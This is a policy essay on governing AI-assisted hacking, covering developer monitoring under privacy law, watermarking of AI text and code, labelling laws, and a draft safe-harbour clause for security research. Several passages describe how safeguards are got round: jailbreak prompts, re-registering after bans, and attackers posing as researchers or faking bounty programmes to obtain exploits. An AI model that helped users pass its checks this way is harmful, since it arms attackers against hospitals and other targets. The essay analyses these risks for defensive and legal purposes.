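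A developer could keep less than the full text of each request, such as its time, the category of anything blocked, and a scrambled code for each target's address. The developer could then see that an account had probed forty different systems without storing a list of them. This would not be perfectly private, because anyone with the scrambling key could scramble a list of hospital addresses and look for matches. Customers could also hold the full logs themselves and release them when the developer flags something. The storage would have to prevent changes so that a malicious customer couldn't delete the logs.

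### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows monitoring but requires the developer to justify it. A company can rely on a "legitimate interest" unless the interests of the people being monitored outweigh it, and the regulation's recitals mention fraud prevention and network security as examples. The developer must collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit, but a developer that stores everyone's conversations for two years in case one proves useful would have trouble defending that. Keeping flagged sessions longer than the rest is easier to justify.

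When a business customer, such as a hospital in France, uses a model under contract, the developer usually handles personal data on the customer's instructions. If the developer also searches that data for its own investigations, it may itself become responsible for that use and need a separate legal basis. Attackers' sessions can also contain other people's data. The French-speaking hacktivist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most information. The GDPR also restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, and a file on a suspected hacker may well count as such data.

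The regulation gives people some protection against wrongful bans. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and when it allows them, it often gives the person a right to human review. Losing a chatbot account may not be serious enough to qualify, though a professional tester who needs the account to earn her living has a stronger case.

### Whether looking creates liability

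Monitoring creates a record of what the developer knew, which a claimant can use against the developer, as the Tumbler Ridge suits show. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to monitor less, keep logs for only a short time and put little in writing.

That advice is sound only if liability depends on what the developer actually knew. American law on child sexual abuse images works roughly this way. An online service must report the images it finds but has no federal duty to search for them, so a service that never looks has little to report. Yet many large platforms search voluntarily, which suggests that reputation and conscience sometimes outweigh the fear of finding something they must report.

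Ignorance is a weaker defence in negligence, which also covers what a reasonable developer would have known. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish accounts of the misuse their monitoring has caught. A claimant could cite these as evidence that monitoring is customary and argue that a developer was careless not to do any. An explicit duty to monitor would strengthen that argument, because failing to monitor would itself be a breach. Developers would gain knowledge that a court may later use, but they would lose most of the advantage of avoiding it.

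A duty to report suspicious use could also push developers towards reporting too much. American banks must monitor for suspicious transactions and report them, and the law protects banks from being sued for doing so. They file more than four million reports a year, and a bank can be penalised for failing to report but risks very little by filing a needless report. An AI developer in the same position would have a strong incentive to report penetration testers too.

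A legislature could reduce that risk by protecting developers that investigate an account in good faith, document the review, and reasonably conclude that the account holder is honest. A reviewer who had seen a tester's valid contract could then close the case without fearing a lawsuit if the tester turned out to be a criminal. The protection should not cover a developer whose staff recognised a break-in at a named hospital and told nobody.

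## Watermarking outputs and tracing their origin

Developers who monitor accounts start with a user and look for signs of misuse, but investigators often start with a suspicious file and have to trace its source. A hospital might give them a strange program found on its server, or a company might give them a fake video of its finance director. They need to find out whether an AI model produced the file and, if so, whose. A watermark, a signed provenance record or the developer's logs might help, but each provides different evidence.

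### Marks, signatures and records

A watermark is part of the output, so it usually remains when someone copies the output. Provenance data is a separate statement attached to a file. The statement might name the model and the time of creation, and the developer signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the developer issued the statement and that nobody has changed the file since. The leading standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers this standard the only technology that meets the metadata rules in the EU's new code of practice on AI-generated content.

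A signature exposes tampering, but it cannot keep provenance metadata attached to a file. TechInformed reports that C2PA's own explainer says people can remove this metadata. Text pasted into an email has nowhere to store it.

Normally, only the developer's logs connect an output to an account. A developer can also store a fingerprint of each output, a short code computed from it, and compare the stored codes with a file the police provide. Fingerprinting leaves the output unchanged and retains less of a client's confidential work than a full transcript does. But it works only if the developer ran the model on its own machines and still has the records.

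### How a text watermark works

Most research on text watermarks builds on a method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A model writes one token at a time, choosing among candidates that it considers more or less likely. If each token is treated as a word, the method works like this:

1. Before each new word, the system feeds a secret key and the last few words into a random number generator, which marks a share g of the vocabulary as "green".
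2. The system raises the scores of the green words, and the model then chooses as usual. It picks green words more often than it otherwise would. The green set keeps changing, so a reader does not notice any favourite words.
3. A detector with the key later works out which words were green at each position and counts them.

The detector does not need the model, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, so a developer could let someone else run it. In an unmarked text of T words, about gT should be green by chance. If the detector finds s green words, it calculates how unusual that number is:

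z = (s − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green (g = 0.5) and the text has 200 words. An unmarked text would have about 100 green words by chance. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 / √50, or 4.24. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

That is strong evidence about a single suspicious document, but much weaker evidence about one picked out of millions by a scanner. A company that scanned 10 million unmarked files would still flag more than 100 of them. The true number may be higher, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that detectors based on the z-score produce more false positives than the formula predicts. The formula also treats each word as an independent test, but real documents contain repeated phrases.

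A developer can make the mark detectable in shorter texts by favouring green words more strongly, but this makes the writing worse. In the 2023 experiments, the average z was above 5 with as few as 35 tokens when the model moderately favoured green words and generated text with a slower method that compares several possible continuations.

### Why code is harder to mark

The watermark relies on the model having more than one plausible next word. The moderate preference in those experiments multiplies a green word's odds by about seven. If a green word and a red (non-green) word are equally likely, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the rules of a programming language make a red word 99.9% certain, the model will still produce it 99.3% of the time. Code is therefore harder to watermark than email, since there is often only one way to complete a line of Python and many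 ways to word a message.

If only 60 of the 200 words in a program were free to vary, the same preference as before would make 65% of them green, which is 39. About half of the other 140 would be green by chance, which is 70. The total would be 109 and z would be 1.27, which about one in ten unmarked programs would reach. At this rate, the program would need about 2,200 words for z to reach 4.24, and many proof-of-concept exploits are much shorter.

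*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduced SWEET, a method that marks only the words where the model has a real choice and counts only those words during detection. In the example, the detector would find 39 green words out of 60, and z would rise to 2.32. However, about one unmarked program in 100 would still score that high.

### Experiments with marked code

Recent experiments confirm that marking code as the model writes it can break the code. *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) tested watermarks on standard sets of short programming problems. It measured how often a detector scored a marked program above an unmarked one, so guessing would score 50%. The watermarks scored 66.5% to 77.7%, while detectors that looked for signs of AI in unmarked code scored 47.6% to 52.0%, no better than guessing. With existing watermarks, however, the model solved only 58% to 62% of the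 problems in one set on its first attempt, a noticeable drop in quality. *SWaRL* (2026) also found that methods such as SWEET were good at detection but significantly reduced correctness. It did better by training the model to write code that its detector could recognise.

Some newer methods add the watermark by making small changes to a finished program that should not affect what it does, such as renaming variables. With *MATRIX* (2026), the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.14% on one problem set and not at all on two others. *RoCoMark* (2026) compared SWEET with three methods that mark finished code, including its own. Those three kept pass rates close to 100%, while SWEET's was lower, especially on harder problems.

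These results are encouraging for ordinary software but less so for exploits, some of which depend on exact bytes or timing that a standard programming test would not check. Developers also can't always test whether a watermark has broken the code. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) used a second model to rewrite finished code with a watermark. It notes that a developer could repeat the rewrite until the code works, but that this would be cumbersome and possible only if tests exist.

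Detection rates also depend on how many false accusations a developer will accept. *PromptMark* (2026) uses instructions to steer the names a model chooses in code. One of its simpler versions caught only 39% of marked programs while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones, and another caught 68% while wrongly flagging 5%. The best version separated marked from unmarked code almost perfectly in one test. However, the researchers noticed that strict naming rules often made the names look forced and the code harder to read.

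Programmers usually edit the code a model writes. They reformat it, rename things to suit their employer's conventions and tidy the comments, without meaning to hide anything. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that a simple edit of this kind, which left the program working as before, greatly reduced the detection rates of two leading code watermarks, including SWEET. It proposes putting marks only where such edits are less likely to change them, and RoCoMark is designed to survive rewriting by another model. But both kinds of mark have to survive every edit made before an investigator sees the code, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a person wrote it.

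### What the labelling laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI produced them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) attributes the extra four months to a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

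The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) that source code falls outside the marking duty, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. The law firm William Fry thinks the exclusion probably also covers comments inside the code, but not documentation or explanations that the same system writes separately. If a penetration tester asks a model for an exploit and a three-page explanation for her client, the developer can leave the exploit unmarked but probably has to mark the explanation. The duty also does not cover commands that an AI agent sends to a server if no person ever sees them.

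A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta also signed, after refusing to sign the earlier code on general-purpose models. Freshfields reports that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and that text needs only one kind of mark because it can't carry metadata. Other content usually needs at least two kinds, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Fingerprinting and internal logs are optional.

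Signatories must also provide a detector, normally free of charge, and make it work with other companies' detectors by 2 February 2027. At present an investigator may have to try each developer's detector in turn. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single marking technique yet meets all the act's requirements for effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability.

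California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote much of it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September and removed the exemption for systems with a million monthly users or fewer. A company that produces a publicly accessible generative AI system must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must include the company, the system and its version, the time of creation, and a unique identifier. The requirement does not cover text, including source code and phishing emails. When the act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately.

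China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes since 1 September 2025. AI services must put visible labels on much of this content. They must also add hidden labels to file metadata to identify the service and give the content a reference number. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels. A service can leave out the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. They do not expressly mention source code, so it is unclear whether a downloaded program counts as a text file that needs a label.

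| Law | In force | Outputs that need a machine-readable mark | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Audio, images, video and text | Outside the duty, according to the Commission |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 | Images, video and audio | Not covered |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Files containing text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes | Not expressly mentioned |

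Legislators wrote these laws mainly to stop AI content from deceiving people, and code rarely deceives anyone in that way. A developer that leaves exploit code unmarked therefore breaks no clear rule in the EU or California. A claimant could still argue that reasonable care required a mark, but the developer could cite the experiments as good evidence that it didn't.

### Deepfakes and phishing

Marking is most useful against deepfakes. Images and recordings have far more room for a hidden pattern than a short program does, and their files can also carry signed metadata. If a fake video of a politician contains a developer's mark, a newsroom can confirm within minutes that AI made it.

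Fraud is harder to stop because the victim has to check for the mark before acting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes a multinational company that lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after scammers faked the chief financial officer and everyone else on a video call except the victim. Metadata in a video file would not have helped on a live call. A watermark might have, but only if the scammers' tool added one and the call software checked for it. A bank would be safer calling the customer back than treating unmarked video as genuine.

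Phishing emails are often too short to watermark reliably. If a 100-word email has the same preference for green words as the earlier example, z is only 3. About one unmarked email in several hundred would score that high, and an email provider handles billions. The EU code also does not require a watermark in texts of under 200 tokens. Even a perfect detector would make a poor spam filter, because many honest people use AI to write emails.

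An investigator could learn more from a whole campaign. If she has 50 different emails of 100 words each, counting the green words in all of them together raises z to about 21. That would be very strong evidence that the criminals used a particular developer's model, and the developer could then look for the account. The calculation works only if the emails really differ, because 50 copies of one message provide no more evidence than one.

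### Malware and vulnerability reports

Watermarks are currently of little use for malware. They are hard to embed in code, and the law does not clearly require them. Malware also often reaches its victim as a compiled program, which may no longer contain the names and layout that carried the mark. Even an intact mark does not reveal what the program does or how to stop it, which is what a hospital needs to know during an attack.

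A mark could still help later by showing investigators which developer to ask. Google was convinced by clues in one exploit that a model had helped write it, but could not tell from them which model. With a mark, Google could have contacted the right developer, which could have searched its logs and closed the account. A developer that stores fingerprints of its outputs could do the same without marking the code, as long as nobody has altered it since.

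Victims who sue could benefit too, because a mark in a thief's code would help prove that he used AI and identify whose model it was. Marks could also give more victims a reason to sue, so a developer has little commercial incentive to mark code unless its competitors do.

Open-source maintainers could use a watermark detector to identify which vulnerability reports a model had written, but not which of the reported flaws were real. A maintainer who discarded every marked report would lose real findings, like the hundreds of Linux flaws that OpenAI's system exploited.

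Marks could also disadvantage some honest researchers. Someone who finds a flaw herself may ask a model to improve the English in her report. The EU rules partly allow for this, since the marking duty does not apply to standard editing, and Reed Smith reports that the final guidelines also exclude AI translations. But a developer may find it simpler to mark all long text, and a maintainer would then see the same mark on her report as on one that a model had invented.

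### Open-weight models

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the software that adds a watermark or signs the file. A business that wants to comply with the EU rules will leave the marking on, but a criminal has no reason to. Much of the material that investigators most want to trace will therefore come from criminals with access to capable open models, and the absence of a mark does not show that a suspicious file was not AI-generated.

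The developer can try to put the mark in the model itself. SWaRL trains a model to produce marked code, so in principle the model could keep doing so after someone downloads the parameters. But further training may weaken this behavior, just as it can weaken refusals. Freshfields reports that the final EU code softened its requirements for model-level marking.

California also puts some responsibility on those who distribute models. From 1 January 2027, a platform that hosts generative AI systems may not knowingly offer one that does not include the required disclosures, according to CalMatters. This should make unmarked image generators harder to find on large platforms, but it probably won't affect models that write only text and code. A developer that knows an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.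 The developer does not have to look for such changes, and it can hardly identify someone who downloaded a copy anonymously.

### When a mark points to the wrong person

Suppose a researcher uses a hosted model to write a proof of concept for a flaw in a hospital booking system. She reports the flaw, waits for the repair and publishes her code so that other hospitals can test their systems. A criminal copies it and attacks a hospital that has not installed the patch. Investigators find a watermark in the code, and the model's developer searches its logs and traces the code to the researcher. The watermark and logs may correctly identify who asked for the code, but they don't show who used it in the attack.

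If antivirus companies treated an AI developer's watermark as a sign of malware, their scanners would block a security researcher's watermarked tool along with a great deal of ordinary software. Suppose, with invented figures, that one program in 10,000 is malicious, and that watermarks appear in 60% of malicious programs and 50% of harmless ones. About one in 8,300 watermarked programs would then be malicious, only slightly more than among all programs, so a scanner should judge a program by what it does.

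Someone could also forge a mark. In a quote in the California committee's analysis, the sponsor of SB 1000 admits that some marking methods are not yet robust against spoofing, which means making content appear to come from a source that did not produce it. A forged watermark could make a developer look responsible for malware that its model never wrote. A signed record is much harder to forge because the forger would need the developer's private key, so a court should give a valid signature more weight than a watermark score.

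Developers can reduce the risk to researchers by designing the watermark to identify the model, not the user. California's law is consistent with this design, since it generally bars the public verification tool from revealing personal information without that person's consent. Investigators who need to identify the user can request the developer's logs through a legal process and compare the dates with the researcher's disclosure. A report to the maintainer dated weeks before the attack would be strong evidence in her favour, though she would still have to explain herself to the police.

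## Drafting a safe harbour for defensive research

If someone uses a researcher's published exploit in an attack, the police may question the researcher, and a regulator may question the developer whose model wrote the exploit. A safe harbour, a rule that protects conduct from liability or sanction if stated conditions are met, could help both. But people use the term for three different protections, and a law can grant one without the others.

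| Who gets the protection | Protection from | Usual conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who tests an AI model for flaws | Lawsuits and account bans by the model's developer | Follow the developer's testing rules, report flaws, avoid harm |
| Someone who uses an AI model to test other systems | Prosecution, lawsuits by the system's owner, and blocks by the model's developer | Have the owner's permission or, in a few countries, meet strict conditions without it |
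| A developer that meets a set standard of care | Regulators' penalties, victims' claims, or both | Publish safety documents, pass an inspection or follow a recognised standard |

### People who test AI models

To find out whether a model will write ransomware, a researcher has to ask it for some, which breaks most developers' usage policies. The developer can then close her account or sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to prevent this.

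Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. The developer treats the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and waives any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer makes it known that she acted in good faith.

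The technical safe harbour protects her account, because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who can no longer log in. The developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testing, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore accounts it should not have suspended. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who was investigating whether the image generator Midjourney plagiarised existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

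In return, the researcher tests only the systems the policy covers and reports flaws promptly. She keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies. The developer must not be the sole judge of whether she acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed the company to decide this alone.

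Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to decide who qualifies. Universities or non-profit groups could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the API keys they hand out. This takes the decision away from a company with an interest in the result, but a researcher without an institution must still find one to vouch for her. The developer could instead let anyone start research without prior approval and offer an independent appeal to those it suspends. That suits the independent researcher better, although a suspension may interrupt her work for weeks.

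Developers were slow to adopt the idea. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Adopters commit to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers whom third parties pursue (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne also says that adopters should not decide alone what counts as good faith and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. The promise resembles the legal safe harbour more than the technical one, because the listed commitments do not include a way to appeal account suspensions.

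It also applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If Anthropic adopted it, a researcher could rely on it when she tested Claude, but not when she used Claude to test a hospital's systems.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which include most software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses. One current exemption lets researchers, whether or not they use AI, break these locks for good-faith security research on a device they acquired lawfully or a system whose owner has agreed.

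The exemption gives no protection under other laws, including the CFAA, as *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out. It also does not let a researcher distribute a lock-breaking tool, because the Librarian has no power to exempt distribution.

In 2023 AI researchers asked for a further exemption to study whether AI systems are trustworthy, including faults such as bias that are not security flaws. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office nonetheless thought three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round rate limits.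 A developer that threatened a researcher under section 1201 for jailbreaking its model would therefore have a weak case, but it could still sue her for breaking its terms of service, and perhaps under the CFAA.

In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security research exemption should therefore last until October 2030. The Office has also grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments on these are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The deadline to petition for new exemptions passed in August, so anyone who missed it will have to wait for the following round.

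### The Justice Department's policy

Someone who uses a model to test a hospital's systems needs protection mainly from the hospital and prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against good-faith security researchers. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must avoid harm, and must use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who demands money to keep quiet about a flaw does not qualify.

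Research done with an AI model can meet this definition, but the policy is still weak protection. It creates no legal rights, so a researcher who is charged anyway cannot use it to get the case dismissed. The department can withdraw it at any time, and it does not bind state prosecutors, foreign police or a company that sues under the CFAA. It also may not cover all research on AI models, as HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Because the policy is addressed to prosecutors, an AI developer can still block a researcher whom none of them would charge.

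Uncertainty about the law also does harm. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), researchers describe abandoning projects, stockpiling flaws or leaving the field because of anti-hacking laws. One emailed people to warn them of a security incident, and police turned up with machine guns. These are individual accounts, so they do not show how often the law stops useful work.

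### Portugal, Britain and Germany

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that some security research is no longer a crime, even without the system owner's consent. The researcher must intend only to find flaws that she did not create and to improve security by reporting them. She may not seek payment beyond her normal professional income, and must report what she finds to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* lists techniques she may not use, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, stealing credentials and installing malware. She must delete the data she obtained within 10 days of the flaw being repaired.

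These bans make sense for an uninvited researcher but would suit a penetration tester poorly, because her client may pay her to send its staff fake phishing emails. Portugal's law deals separately with tests that the owner has agreed to.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for good-faith research. The Home Office lets researchers report flaws in its systems through HackerOne, but Digital Watch's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks* reports experts' concern that researchers who follow the department's rules could still be prosecuted. The CyberUp campaign wants a defence under which a court would consider the researcher's intent and competence, and whether their actions were proportionate and likely to do more good than harm. Computer Weekly reports that campaigners believe this would let security professionals do essential research without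 fear of prosecution. According to Zukas's *Britain Is Finally Giving Security Researchers the Legal Cover* (2026), the government announced in May 2026 that it would reform the act through a National Security Bill.

In Germany, prosecutors can charge researchers who find and report a flaw, as HGI's *Whitepaper "White Hat Hacking in Research" Now Available* warns. Section 202a of the criminal code punishes people who get past a security measure to reach data not meant for them. Section 202c covers making or obtaining programs whose purpose is to commit that offence, so anyone who asks a model for an exploit may risk prosecution. In January 2024 a court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password stored in a company's software, used it to open a database of customer records, and reported the problem. That November the justice ministry published a draft law to permit access by someone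 who intended to find and report a flaw and went no further than necessary. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft lapsed.

Without a clear rule, researchers depend on officials' discretion. *Protecting Good Faith Security Research*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, describes students in Malta who faced criminal charges after reporting flaws in an app to its developers. The president later pardoned them.

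Portugal's fixed conditions are the most useful of these models for a drafter. A researcher can check in advance whether she meets them, whereas she could only guess how a British court would judge proportionality. An AI developer could also copy the conditions into its terms of use. But neither approach would make a developer's classifier less likely to block her.

### Developers who meet a set standard

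A legislature can also protect developers themselves if they meet a standard. Three recent American bills and one Texas statute do this on quite different terms.

| Measure | What the developer must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, US Senate bill, 2025 | Publish technical details of the model and explain its limits to professional users | Immunity from civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the model to serve a client, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct |
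| California SB 813, early version, 2025 | Obtain certification from a private body that the state has approved | A defence in suits over injury or property damage |
| Illinois SB 3444, as introduced, 2026 | Publish safety and transparency reports, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Protection from liability for disasters, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
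| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | Find its own violation, for example by red-team testing | Protection from penalties under the act; the act also excuses a developer when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way |

The RISE Act would do little to protect developers in a hacking case, because a hacker is not a professional serving a client. The Texas act limits only enforcement by the state, so a hacked hospital could still sue for negligence. SB 813 would have made such a suit much harder to win. SB 3444 would have blocked claims over the worst attacks, when victims have the most to recover, but not ordinary hacking claims.

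Illinois also asked for little in return. A developer could publish a report describing weak safeguards and still qualify, as long as it did not act recklessly. Ohio set a stricter condition in 2018, when it gave companies that suffer data breaches a defence against negligence claims if they can prove that they followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. That works because mature standards for protecting data exist. For the misuse of AI models, NIST has produced only a draft, so a legislature that removed victims' claims now would be relying on an unfinished standard.

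A narrower protection is easier to justify. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed with an expiry date, broadly protected organisations from liability for sharing information for cybersecurity purposes. A similar rule could protect a developer that warns a hospital about an attack in progress. It would encourage such warnings without excusing the developer's other conduct.

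A safe harbour of this kind could also help defenders, because a developer with less to fear from lawsuits has less reason to block their requests. But the standard would have to be based on wrongly blocked requests as well as attacks stopped.

### From one sentence to a clause

Disclose.io proposes adding one sentence to each state's frontier AI law. The sentence would state that nothing in the act requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor the use of a model for good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. The group concedes that the acts contain no such requirement, but expects developers' lawyers to find the sentence useful in audits.

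The sentence has two weaknesses. It protects a developer only if the user really has permission, which the developer often cannot see. If the user lied, the research was not authorised and the developer is not protected, so a cautious developer may keep refusing. The sentence also exempts developers from monitoring research, although monitoring is how they would notice a tester moving from her client's network to somebody else's.

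A fuller clause could protect a developer that was deceived despite making sensible checks. This version borrows from the Justice Department's definition of good faith, Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, and the conditions in Portugal's law and in the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. The time limits are starting points.

1. *Purpose.* The user is looking for, testing or repairing a security flaw, and will use the results mainly to improve security.
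2. *Authorisation.* The owner or operator of every live system that the user tests has agreed to it, in a contract or in published rules, and the user stays within that permission. A user who works only on equipment she controls, with software she may lawfully run, needs no other permission.
3. *Care with data.* The user takes only the data she needs to prove the flaw. If she reaches other people's personal data that her permission does not cover, she stops and reports it. She deletes any personal data within 10 days of the repair.
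4. *Disclosure.* The user promptly reports a new flaw to whoever can repair it. She keeps the details confidential for 90 days, unless they agree on another period or attackers are already using the flaw.
5. *Records.* The user keeps proof of her permission and a log of her targets, times and commands for two years.
6. *Developer's checks.* Before its model builds a working exploit or attacks a live system, the developer confirms the user's identity. For a live system, it also reads the published rules or confirms the permission with the owner, using contact details it found independently. It limits the model to the agreed targets and dates.
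7. *Effect.* Nothing in this act requires a developer to refuse or restrict research that meets conditions 1 to 5. A developer that made the checks in condition 6, and reasonably believed that the research met the other conditions, does not breach this act by helping with it. The developer may pause an account while it checks, but must restore it if the research qualifies.
8. *Other rights.* This clause does not affect the claims of anyone harmed or any duty under another law.

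The word "mainly" in the first condition allows testers to be paid for their work. A ban on all financial motives would exclude nearly everyone in the profession, including bug bounty hunters.

Conditions 3 and 5 could conflict, because a researcher who deletes everything may be unable to prove what she did. The clause therefore requires her to keep a log of commands and delete the patient records. If she may later need to show which file she opened, she can keep its digital fingerprint, which does not reveal the contents.

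The 90 days in condition 4 come from ordinary disclosure practice, but AI may make that period too long. If a researcher's model can find a flaw, a criminal's model may find it within the same 90 days. The researcher and the maintainer can agree on a shorter period, and the clause lets the researcher disclose the flaw publicly once attacks have begun.

Condition 6 applies only to exploits and live attacks, so a hospital employee who wants help reading logs or installing a patch does not have to prove anything. The check is much quicker when an owner publishes disclosure rules that give permission, because the AI developer can read them for itself. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that security agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance on running disclosure programmes in July 2026, and that it includes safe-harbour wording.

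### Testing the clause on four users

In the first case, a hospital has hired a tester to attack its booking system. The developer checks her identity and phones the executive who signed her contract. It should not ask the hospital's security desk, because in a red-team exercise the desk staff may not know that a test is under way. The developer then limits the model's help to the booking system and the agreed two weeks, and the model writes her exploit. If another company runs the booking system, she also needs that company's permission, either by direct agreement or through its published testing rules.

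Her duty to report may be harder to meet. Suppose the flaw is in commercial software that hundreds of clinics use, and her contract forbids her to tell anyone but the hospital. The hospital cannot repair the software, so under condition 4 she must tell its maker. Before she starts, she should add an exception to her contract that allows this, since the safe harbour clause does not override a promise of confidentiality.

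A researcher who examines open-source software on her own computer needs no one else's permission, so she meets the authorisation condition as long as her tests stay on that machine. The AI developer only has to confirm her identity. If the model runs her tests as an agent, the developer can also block the model's network access. But the developer cannot stop her from copying the finished exploit and using it elsewhere, so this part of the clause is the easiest to abuse.

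A drafter could close that gap by excluding such research from the safe harbour, but this would leave out many of the independent researchers who most need the protection. Requiring researchers to report the flaws to a maintainer is a better safeguard. If a researcher asks for exploits against ten new flaws and reports none of them, the developer has good reason to suspend her account.

The bounty hunter begins with permission and then exceeds it. An online shop's published rules cover its website, where she finds a login token and uses it to enter a supplier's payroll server. The clause protects her work on the website but not her entry to the payroll server. The supplier never agreed to the shop's rules, so it can complain to the police or sue her. HackerOne's safe harbour would not help much, because adopting it does not widen a programme's scope.

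The clause still gives her a reason to stop and report what happened. A prosecutor could tell from her log whether she left after a minute or spent the night copying salaries, and under the Justice Department's policy could treat an honest mistake very differently from theft. The developer has more to explain, because if it had limited the model to the shop's website, she could have gone further only without the model's help. If it set no limit, it fails condition 6 and loses its protection.

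The attacker with a forged letter never qualifies, because he has neither permission nor an honest purpose. The developer's protection depends on how it checked the letter. If it accepted a PDF with a hospital's logo and made no call, it has no protection. The clause requires contact details from another source because the number on a forged letter probably leads to the attacker's accomplice. A call to the hospital's published number would expose most forgeries. If a corrupt manager at the hospital confirmed the test, the developer still made the required check and does not breach the act.

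Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer receives 1,000 permission letters, 20 of them forged, and phones the client to check each one. If each call takes 15 minutes and the calls expose 18 of the forgeries, the developer spends 250 hours, or about 14 hours for each forgery it catches. That is a reasonable use of time if the alternative is a working exploit aimed at a hospital, but the wait could still annoy the 980 honest testers, especially if the client is slow to answer.

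### Attackers who claim to be researchers

One objection to a legal safe harbour is that criminals will claim to be researchers, as the espionage group that used Claude Code did in 2025. Longpre and colleagues answer that their safe harbour depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. A criminal who stole data or hid a flaw would fail the conditions, so a false claim would not protect him.

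This works well for a promise not to sue or prosecute. It does not work for access to a model, because by the time a court examines an attacker's conduct, he already has the exploit and may live in a country that will not extradite him. A law that obliged developers to accept a user's word would therefore make attacks easier, so the clause requires checks before the model builds an exploit and leaves the user's data handling and reporting to be judged later.

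Careful attackers will adapt to the clause. They can pass all of the developer's checks by registering a company, publishing a bounty programme for a server they control, and asking for an exploit that also works on other people's servers. The clause slows them down and makes them leave a trail of documents, but it cannot stop them. A developer may therefore reasonably decline to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, even when the paperwork is in order.

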